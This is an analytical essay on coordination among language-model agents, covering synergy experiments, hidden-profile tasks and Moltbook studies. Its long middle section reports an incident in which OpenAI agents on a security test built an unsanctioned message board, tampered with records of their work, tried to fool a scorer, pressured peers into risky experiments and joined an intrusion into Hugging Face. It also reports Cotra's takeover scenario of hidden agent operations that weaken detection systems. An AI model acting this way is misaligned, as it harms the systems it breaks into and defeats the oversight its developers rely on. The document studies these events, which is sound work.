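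Agents that can communicate may still all make the same choices. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together while each created something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, and those working on similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents could also talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. They still all betrayed one another at the same moment.

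This tendency to match can also help agents coordinate. In game theory, a focal point is an option that stands out, so people who can't communicate may all choose it, hoping the others will too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to more than 20 models. Shared habits might be enough for two copies of a model to leave files where the other would look, without communicating. These habits are a disadvantage when agents need to do different things, such as search different parts of a program.

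In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents' behaviour probably reflects both a common cause and contact between them. The contact is explicit when they have a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war would only cut everyone's margins and offered to divide up the market.

The version without a private channel is harder to interpret. In the standard theory of this game, sellers with identical goods and costs undercut one another until they all charge what the goods cost them. Prices that match to the penny are therefore expected under perfect competition as well as under collusion, though colluding sellers would match well above cost. Anthropic doesn't give the prices for this version, and even high prices could come from identical agents making the same calculation.

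### Measuring synergy

Measuring how much a group knows jointly might distinguish coordination from similarity. In the earlier example of two coins, each result can be written as a bit, 0 or 1. Agent A sees one bit, agent B sees the other, and the outcome is whether the bits match. If A sees a 1, the outcome depends entirely on B's bit, so the chance of a match is still one half. A's bit alone therefore provides no information about the outcome, and neither does B's. Together the two bits determine the outcome, so they provide one full bit of information, all of which is synergy.

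If instead both agents see the same coin, and the outcome is how that coin landed, each already has the whole bit and the second agent adds nothing. This is redundancy. Partial information decomposition divides what two agents reveal about an outcome T into four parts:

I(A, B; T) = U_A + U_B + R + S

U_A is the information only A has, U_B is the information only B has, R is the redundancy, and S is the synergy. In the two-coin example, S is 1 and the other parts are 0. With one shared coin, R is 1 and the other parts are 0.

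Synergy doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. The two coins have as much synergy as possible about whether they match, even though neither affects the other. Synergy still looks like a promising sign of coordination, because copies that behave alike produce redundancy instead.

### Riedl's guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a game where agents have to behave differently from one another to succeed. Each of ten agents guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there are. After each round they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

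Suppose ten agents have a target of 137. If they all guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140. Identical agents will go back and forth between the two forever. To reach 137, three must guess 13 while the other seven guess 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and asked agents to consider what roles the others might be playing and to adjust their own guesses to complement them.

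To measure synergy, Riedl recorded whether each guess was above or below an equal share of the target. One test applied the decomposition to every pair of agents, with their next two guesses as the outcome. In another, Riedl checked whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than the summed contributions of the agents' separate guesses did.

Common cause is a serious problem here because all the agents receive the same feedback, so their guesses tend to rise and fall together. Riedl therefore compared the real records with shuffled ones. Swapping guesses among agents within each round leaves every total unchanged but destroys any steady roles. Reordering the rounds breaks the link between the agents' guesses and what came before. Riedl also used a baseline of simple programs that follow the feedback mechanically and can't adapt to one another.

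In the pair test, 32 per cent of groups showed significant synergy, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The results of the whole-group test were less clear. Only 3.5 per cent of groups passed individually, fewer than expected by chance, but the combined result from all the groups was highly significant.

Riedl concludes that the prompt about other agents' roles turned collections of agents into real collectives. With that prompt, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error, but not with the other prompts. Agents also differed from one another more consistently. However, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. The pair test found synergy in 18 per cent of these groups, against 37 per cent with the plain prompt and 44 per cent with personas. The prompt therefore seems to have increased alignment more than synergy.

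The choice of control also matters. When Riedl divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy but the groups prompted about roles did not. Subtracting the behaviour of the mechanical programs gave the opposite result. The evidence that some synergy exists seems reasonably secure, but the evidence about which prompt produces it does not.

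The game's feedback rule could also create some synergy among agents that never adapt to one another, because whether the total is too high depends on all the guesses at once. The mechanical programs are meant to control for this, but they are identical and do not vary their guesses at random. A stricter baseline would use programs that search separately with some randomness, or would combine agents from different groups that happened to have the same target.

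### Whether synergy improved performance

The three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates with GPT-4.1. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both. This makes sense in this game, because agents have to work towards the same target while dividing up the guesses. Riedl estimated that the prompt about roles raised success by about three percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the uncertainty range just includes zero.

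Synergy's effect on success is difficult to measure because a group stops as soon as it succeeds. Groups that struggle play longer and have more time to develop roles, so synergy could appear to cause failure. To avoid this, Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and adjusted statistically for the 23 per cent of groups that finished sooner.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for nearly every combination. Their success rates were:

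| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and others' roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas alone account for most of the improvement. They give the agents different starting points, much like the baseline of deliberately varied prompts suggested earlier. Riedl found that it didn't matter which personas a group had. Asking agents to think about each other added little and may have hurt Qwen3, whose agents often got stuck in loops of reasoning about what the others might guess.

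These results don't show that a group can do more than one agent, and Riedl says the experiment wasn't designed to. A single agent that controlled the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. High synergy in this game means the agents are partly overcoming the handicap of dividing up an easy task. A detector based on synergy might find groups that coordinate, but it wouldn't show whether they had become more capable.

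### Pooling what each agent knows

Groups have more to gain when their members hold different facts. Most of Anthropic's four-agent groups failed at such a task, with success rates of 17 to 36 per cent. Random voting would succeed 31 per cent of the time, which is how often the better option would get at least three votes if each agent tossed a coin. Only groups running Mythos 5 did much better, succeeding about 85 per cent of the time.

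Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 of these tasks and tested 15 models on them in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents must decide where to send people in an emergency. The facts they all share make a hill look like the worst choice and a city across a bridge look attractive. Only one agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

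Across all the tasks and models, groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, and single agents with all the facts 80.7 per cent. Larger groups did worse. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people on three of the tasks:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Discussion closed about a third of the gap for the agents and about half for the people. Some of the agents' improvement may not come from shared facts, since even irrelevant messages raised scores in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's similar experiment. GPT-4.1's 23.3 per cent is also lower than guessing among three options would achieve.

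The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it. They failed because they didn't ask what others knew, and settled on an answer that fitted the facts they had in common. People do this too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of many such studies, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew.

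These tasks are harder than much ordinary work. Li and colleagues kept only those generated tasks in which an agent with partial information was nearly always wrong, and they didn't tell the agents that their facts differed. Agents that know they have different records might ask more questions. Simple discussion rules also improved the results considerably, though the researchers had to supply them.

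Pooling information matters a great deal for joint capability, because differences in what agents can access are among the best reasons to expect a group to do what no member can. Poor pooling has probably limited such groups so far, but Anthropic's results suggest that this limit can disappear quickly. The difference between Mythos 5 and the other models appeared only when agents had to work in groups. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100 per cent with every model, so testing agents alone would have shown almost no difference.

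## The message board built by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Researchers deliberately created the groups in these experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a security test, but the agents found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages.

The fullest account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

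Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They broke into computer systems and tampered with some records of their own work. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Why the agents started writing to one another

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, with budgets of different sizes, some enough to last for days.

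Many of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Agents with easy tasks presumably finished before they had any reason to look around.

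The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It worked for hours, concluded that the weakness in its task could never reveal the flag, and posted a request for ideas late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches, so the board grew partly because there were more agents to join it.

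Other agents had started a board about five hours earlier in another part of the store, but PHASEONE10841 didn't know about it, so at least two agents had the idea separately. PHASEONE10841 seems to have thought that the agents around it had all discovered messaging for themselves.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flag. Instead, most of the group's work over the next few days went into finding a general way to fool the check they expected. The intrusion, too, was mainly an attempt to learn more about the scorer.

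### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found the board. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes, and PHASEONE10841 sent them in a compressed file, reasoning that the new agent could "take over research".

The newcomer decided there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that started with one of its assignments.

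Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* makes the result sound more orderly than it was by calling it "a sprawling hierarchy". Nine in ten assignments came from other agents, and the newcomer's share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent two days later. A different set of agents coordinated the intrusion. Several agents took on directing others, but nobody had appointed them, so this still counts as decentralised coordination.

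Giving orders was also a small part of the activity on the board. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their wording and classified about 37,000 as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions or requests, and only 3,800 as coordination, though some of the requests were probably assignments too. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed small teams, but the board mostly seems to have worked like the forums in the experiments on long tasks, where agents read one another's findings and chose what to do next.

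The agents kept changing how they communicated. At first every message went into one long list, which soon took up 14 megabytes, a lot of text for an agent to load each time it checked for a reply. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later another agent created its own, apparently without having seen the first. Other agents used this one, and the arrangement began to spread. One agent looked at a new mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and set up its own, which eventually held 124 entries. By 13 July about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

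The mailboxes are an example of both common cause and contact. Copies of one model had the same problem and separately thought of the same solution, which they could have done without communicating. The later agent copied a mailbox it had read, which it could do only because the agents shared a channel.

Agents also agreed on words for managing shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and a shared file could have an owner, the only agent allowed to change it. One such file disappeared, and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated, unsure whether breaking the ownership rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent for taking over.

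Vetoes could also restrain the group. One agent asked the board whether it could email a real person to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. Both were taking part in unauthorised work at the time.

Names on the board were only text, so any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began to use digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages.

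### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, or ruin its only chance of completing its task. Early on 9 July an agent reported that its machine had unexpectedly reset, and others tried to work out whether they could cause a reset deliberately. One agent with little budget left agreed to try after another urged it to. It announced what it was about to do and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes or so, the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone against repeating the test.

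Agents also ran experiments on the scorer, which started only after an agent had finished, when that agent could learn nothing more. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. The first attempts, on 9 July, showed that this was possible but revealed very little. The coordinator with the large budget then put other agents in charge of the project and told them to recruit volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. The attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early the next day, a volunteer with technical help from about half a dozen other agents sent back one small piece of information about how the scorer ran.

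Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off by two hours, another told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have given in. However, the agent that had first proposed the scoring experiments cancelled its own minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

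Many of the agents that volunteered for these sacrifices thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their flag in a way that they thought the scorer would punish, so they expected to fail whatever they did. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". This was also wrong, because the scorer had no such check and an agent in that position could have passed by submitting the flag. It gave up that chance so that others could investigate a check that didn't exist.

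Altruism also doesn't seem to have been the main reason agents joined the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could give several reasons, and the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. Agents with the same problem would have had good reason to cooperate even if each pursued only its own task.

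Self-interest doesn't fully explain why the agents posted to the board. An agent that cared only about its own task could have used what it read there and contributed nothing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind, and agents often shared discoveries that were of no use to themselves.

### Breakdowns and a false belief

The group's rules often failed. One agent announced an important step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another posted a HOLD, but someone changed its work anyway, so a job it had prepared would now do the wrong thing. Agents set off false alarms while testing their scoring experiments and apologised to the board. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

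The machine resets illustrate how well the group could reason. Agents first blamed memory errors, then dropped the idea when others reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory. One agent predicted when the next wave would come, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Later, another agent predicted a wave from the gap between two earlier ones and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no reset came at that time. Eventually an agent built a system that automatically recorded resets as they happened.

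So the agents could correct a mistake when the evidence kept arriving. They had no such evidence about the scorer, because an agent that submitted its answer was shut down and couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. Agents therefore told each other that the scorer was strict without testing it, and PHASEONE10841 repeated this when it passed its work on. Agents even warned newcomers not to look at the flag that would have let them pass.

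The intrusion gave agents much faster feedback because they could see at once whether something had worked. One agent made the first breakthrough on 11 July, and a second reproduced it and posted a version that others could use. The share of agents on the board that had taken part in the intrusion then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. This resembles the five-step chain described earlier and fits Park and colleagues' finding that communication helps when agents can tell whether a discovery is an improvement.

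This rapid change in what agents were doing isn't itself a capability jump. They may have joined the intrusion partly because many others had. One agent reasoned that the intrusion was outside its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This resembles the conformity seen in the letter-choosing experiments.

### Whether the group could do more than its members

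Wijk and colleagues think that contact extended what the agents could do. They judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. These included building shared tools, setting up a system for monitoring resets and learning about the scorer.

The scoring experiments are the clearest case. A lone agent can't learn from an experiment whose result arrives after it has stopped, and neither can any number of agents working separately, so learning from one meets the earlier definition of a capability jump. But the task is very narrow. By 13 July, the experiments were known to have revealed a little about the scorer, which other volunteers used to plan further experiments, but no way to fool it.

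The intrusion matters more but is harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues attribute the intrusion's main breakthroughs to different agents, which suggests that passing on finished steps was important. But OpenAI credits the main chain of steps to "an instance" of its research model. If that means a single agent, one agent did much of the essential work, perhaps using other agents' discoveries, and hundreds more repeated or extended it. Two agents also separately made the same early breakthrough in OpenAI's own systems, so an agent working alone could complete at least some of the steps.

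The number of agents alone could explain some of the rest, since 1,200 agents searching separately may well make a discovery that any one of them would be very unlikely to make. But without a board, the agent that made it couldn't tell the others and would have to make every later discovery itself.

The group never achieved its main aim in the period the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The failure isn't an entirely fair test of the group, though, because many of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the intrusion's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the group ended the runs. Those agents probably never had the chance to submit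 an answer.

Using the message board could have raised or lowered the agents' test scores. An agent that read the board could learn how to produce a flag that would pass, but could also pick up a mistaken reason not to submit it. The investigators didn't look closely at the agents' final submissions, so it is unknown whether coordination helped or hurt their scores. Some agents also used the board to look for legitimate solutions. A test designed to measure single agents may therefore have partly measured a group.

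No run can serve as an uncoordinated baseline. Tens of thousands of other agents worked on the test without joining the board, but comparing them with the agents that joined would be misleading, because those that joined tended to have harder tasks and more time.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly secure, but accounts of who organised what are less so. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These AI analysts often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and Wijk and colleagues warn that they may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model also used by about 5 per cent of the agents in the intrusion.

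### How spontaneous it was

The other 95 per cent or so ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. In training, OpenAI's main models learn to use an official tool for dividing a job among a few helpers. In rare cases, agents that didn't have the tool used whatever shared storage they could find, and the training process reinforced this behaviour.

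The first note in OpenAI's timeline dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run was missing a file it needed, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a request in the package store. The next day other agents began finding notes like this and adding their own. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

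On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased all the old messages. The managers handling the problem hadn't yet understood what the board meant. The agents that OpenAI launched the next day had no old messages to read, but some of them were writing to one another again within about 20 hours, so the habit had survived in the model.

*I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) describes the group's behaviours as having "emerged spontaneously". The agents' training history makes this hard to accept, at least for their use of improvised channels. OpenAI says only that the training "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents, and it reports no comparison with a model that lacked this training. Still, it is much less surprising that two agents independently started boards on the same day if both ran on a model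 that had already learned to use improvised channels.

Neither report suggests that OpenAI trained the agents to use mailboxes, vetoes or signed messages. But the agents didn't have to invent these from nothing, because programmers have used file ownership, locks and digital signatures for decades, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. As with the naming game, the source of these habits matters little for judging what a group can do, but more for predicting where such groups will form again. Developers want agents that persist and work well in teams, so other models may well acquire the same habits.

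The conditions of the test also contributed. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions from OpenAI's public products. This result concerns break-ins and doesn't show whether agents under the same instructions would still write to one another.

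The agents organised themselves in the sense that no person or program gave them roles. But their training had prepared them to look for one another, and they had a strong reason to do so because many of the test's tasks were impossible.

### What commentators made of it

In its discussion of security, OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a collective of agents attacking others without authorisation, and says companies should expect criminals to copy the idea. In its discussion of alignment, however, it describes the incident as an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. These descriptions could both be true, because people who want such a collective can deliberately create the conditions for it, however rarely they occur by accident.

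Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming personal view that week. In the public cases of models gaming their tests from six months earlier, a single agent typically edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. Cotra worries that after another step of the same size, agents might try to maintain a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to find them. Cotra expects leading agents to be able to start such an operation within six months.

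This argument relies mainly on the agents' aims, their numbers and their readiness to cooperate, which the transcripts document fairly well. It doesn't require a measured gain from coordination. But its later stages assume that a group could keep a long, difficult plan on track, and the July group spent most of its effort on a check that nobody was running. The agents also did little to hide from people, as Cotra acknowledges. Future agents may be better at both, but there is no agreed scale for judging whether this incident is halfway to a takeover.

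Others described the group in human terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story of OpenAI's agents from May to July as the rise of successive civilisations. Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, argues that the agents behaved as a tribe, with norms, sacrifices and institutions, and that a tribe is more powerful than a swarm whose members only respond to their neighbours. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, objects to Patel's anthropomorphic framing in a criticism published by the university.

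The comparison with a tribe is partly apt, because the agents passed work on to successors and copied one another's conventions. On 19 July, agents running a different model found and used material that the earlier group had left behind. But a human tribe has years to find out which of its customs work, whereas most of this group's activity took place over about four days. Many of the group's customs also came from software engineering.

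Venkatesh Rao's essay, written with AI assistance, is more useful for judging what the case shows. Rao distinguishes three kinds of autonomy. The agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they developed an ultimate goal of their own. The reasons agents gave for joining the intrusion mostly fit this. Of the 100 agents Wijk and colleagues examined, nearly all wanted to know about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, which could help them pass the test. But 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Rao also lists less dramatic explanations for the cooperation, such as learned habits of teamwork, imitation of roles and reciprocity.

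Rao reports security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's view that an attack is impressive only relative to the defences it meets. OpenAI ran persistent agents with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated system and didn't watch them closely enough. That seems to explain how the agents got so far. But weak defences don't explain why agents divided up work or risked their own tasks, and Rao argues that an ordinary security failure can still involve an unusual form of organisation.

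Rao mainly asks for experiments in which the competing explanations predict different results. The obvious one would repeat the test many times, with a working message board in only half of the runs. A third set of runs could show agents messages from an unrelated task, like the placebo in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates, to check whether the messages' content mattered. Researchers can't do this with the original model because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. Wijk and colleagues were never able to question it.

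## Studies of agents meeting on open platforms

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, with agents posting in topical forums, commenting and voting, while people are supposed only to watch. Nobody knows which model each agent on Moltbook runs on or what task it has, whereas OpenAI knows both for the agents it ran in July.

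### How agents joined and what they seemed to do

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents joined Moltbook. Owners ran their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on the owner's computer. An owner installed Moltbook's instructions and verified the agent by email and a post on X. OpenClaw then activated the agent every few hours (every 30 minutes from 5 February), fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server, and had the agent work through it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

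Moltbook soon reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 that had posted or commented. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts that had verified agents, nearly all of them only one each. This count may be higher than Wiz's partly because more people joined later. One person can also open many X accounts, and 71 per cent of the accounts that had verified agents had neither a picture nor a biography.

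Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language. elsiejang1's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's reaction that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network". His view is close to the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

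These behaviours were rarer than the headlines suggested. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found Crustafarianism in 0.51 per cent of early posts and anti-human content in 0.43 per cent. Moltbook held 1.3 million posts by early March, so even a behaviour found in one of every 100,000 posts would have appeared about 13 times, enough for a news story. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

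### Separating agents from their owners

Li tried to work out which accounts were acting by themselves from the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post will do so at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = s / m

where m is the average time between an account's posts and s is the standard deviation of those times. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as under human influence. By this test 15.3 per cent of accounts were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were under human influence, and the rest were unclear. The test needs at least five posts, which excluded 82 per cent of the 55,932 authors.

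Li checked the method using an outage at the start of February, when a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, so Li expected the accounts that people were actively steering to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, against 36.9 per cent overall.

However, Li also reports that the share of regular accounts jumped from 9.2 per cent before the outage to 47.9 per cent in the three days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents coming back before people did. The two explanations contradict each other, and the second can't be right if every agent needed its owner to log it in. The accounts that returned first may have had the most attentive owners, regardless of who was writing the posts.

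Irregular timing is also weak evidence of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found that 99 had irregular timing. One of them had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. The change of schedule on 5 February also causes a problem, because it fell within Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for nine days and then exactly every 30 minutes for five would have a CoV of about 1.2, so Li's test would label it as under human influence even though it never departed from its schedule.

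Li traced six of the famous behaviours to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If just 15.3 per cent of accounts count as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

Li's other evidence is that the behaviours became less common after the outage, as if people had been sustaining them. Talk of consciousness fell to about two-fifths of its earlier share of posts. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions, fell further, to about a quarter. A fall after the outage therefore doesn't show that people were behind a behaviour, since the novelty may just have worn off.

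So Li hasn't shown that people wrote the manifestos, but there is still good reason to doubt that agents came up with them unprompted. The breach revealed that anyone could post as any agent. Even an agent that keeps perfectly to its schedule has a personality file written by its owner, who can use it to tell the agent to act as a prophet.

The clearest coordination Li found was probably directed by a person. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the first part of Li's sample, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one operator ran all four accounts from a script, but notes that their comments were more varied than usual, which could also point to several operators.

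### Whether agents influenced one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether agents changed in response to what they encountered on Moltbook. They treated every account as an agent and didn't try to identify human steering.

Their first test was whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's history into groups of ten posts and checked whether each group was more similar to the most popular posts in the previous group than to the least popular ones. As a baseline, they shuffled the votes and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, so agents didn't seem to be learning what was popular.

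For each comment an agent made on a post, the second test compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after. If the agent had picked up ideas from the post it commented on, its later posts should have been more like that post. On average, they were no more like it than the earlier ones were, and the same comparison using a random post from that day gave much the same result.

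This is good evidence against large, lasting changes in what agents wrote about, but the tests could easily miss smaller ones. If an agent wrote a single post under another's influence and then went back to its usual subjects, that post would barely change an average of 20 posts. The vote test had little data to use, because more than half of all posts got no upvotes. Neither test would detect an agent that copied a useful piece of code but kept writing about the same things.

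A later study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), covers 100 days and about 179,000 agents. It measured how similar the posts were within 42 forums. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight, while the vocabularies of different forums drifted apart. Agents that stayed for at least ten of the 18 weeks didn't grow more alike in any of the forums that had converged, which suggests that the convergence didn't come from agents learning the local way of speaking.

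Li, Han and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by who joined and who left. Newcomers' first posts were more similar to the forum they chose than to another forum picked at random, scoring 0.47 against 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical. Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average against 3.4. A forum can therefore develop a distinct character even if no agent changes how it posts.

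Imitation could also explain the first posts, because an agent usually reads the feed before it writes. If it copies what it has just read, it will match the forum from its first post and have no need to adapt later. Sorting and imitation would therefore look the same in these data. The agents' prompts might help to tell them apart, but they aren't public. An agent's owner may also have chosen the forum for it.

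### One checklist for everyone

Agents on Moltbook also had an unusually direct common cause, since they all kept fetching the same instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the instruction files and compared activity before and after each change:

| Date in 2026 | Change to the instructions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | New agents' first-day actions fell 88% |
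| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts fell 83% there |
| About 1 March | No posting "just because it's been a while" | Daily posts fell 48% |

Someone who saw only the posts in early March would have seen thousands of agents with different owners go quiet at the same time, and might have suspected that they had agreed to. These comparisons also have no control group, and the population was changing quickly, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But an 88 per cent change on the day a limit starts is hard to explain by anything other than the limit.

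The checklist may also explain why exchanges between the agents were so one-sided. In 91.4 per cent of the threads with comments, the agent that started the thread never replied, and only 3.3 per cent of the links between agents went both ways. Until March, the checklist had no step for looking at replies. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents are bad at working together. Most agents there had no shared task and no instruction to continue a conversation, whereas OpenAI's agents were seeking help with a problem.

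### Whether groups on Moltbook solved anything

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) comes closest to measuring a coordination gain. Yee and Koh searched 60,045 technical threads for collaborations, which they defined as at least three agents exchanging at least five comments over at least half an hour, and found 164. They compared these with single-agent threads of similar length in the same forums.

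The collaborations scored 0.88 standard deviations worse, and only 11 threads, or 6.7 per cent of them, reached the level that Yee and Koh counted as success. But the score gives credit for containing code, including tests, being parseable by a computer, and having comments of suitable length and tone, rather than for solving a problem. A group that found a bug and explained it in two sentences would score badly. Yee and Koh also point out that groups may form around harder problems. The low scores therefore don't establish that collaboration made the results worse, though they give no sign that it helped.

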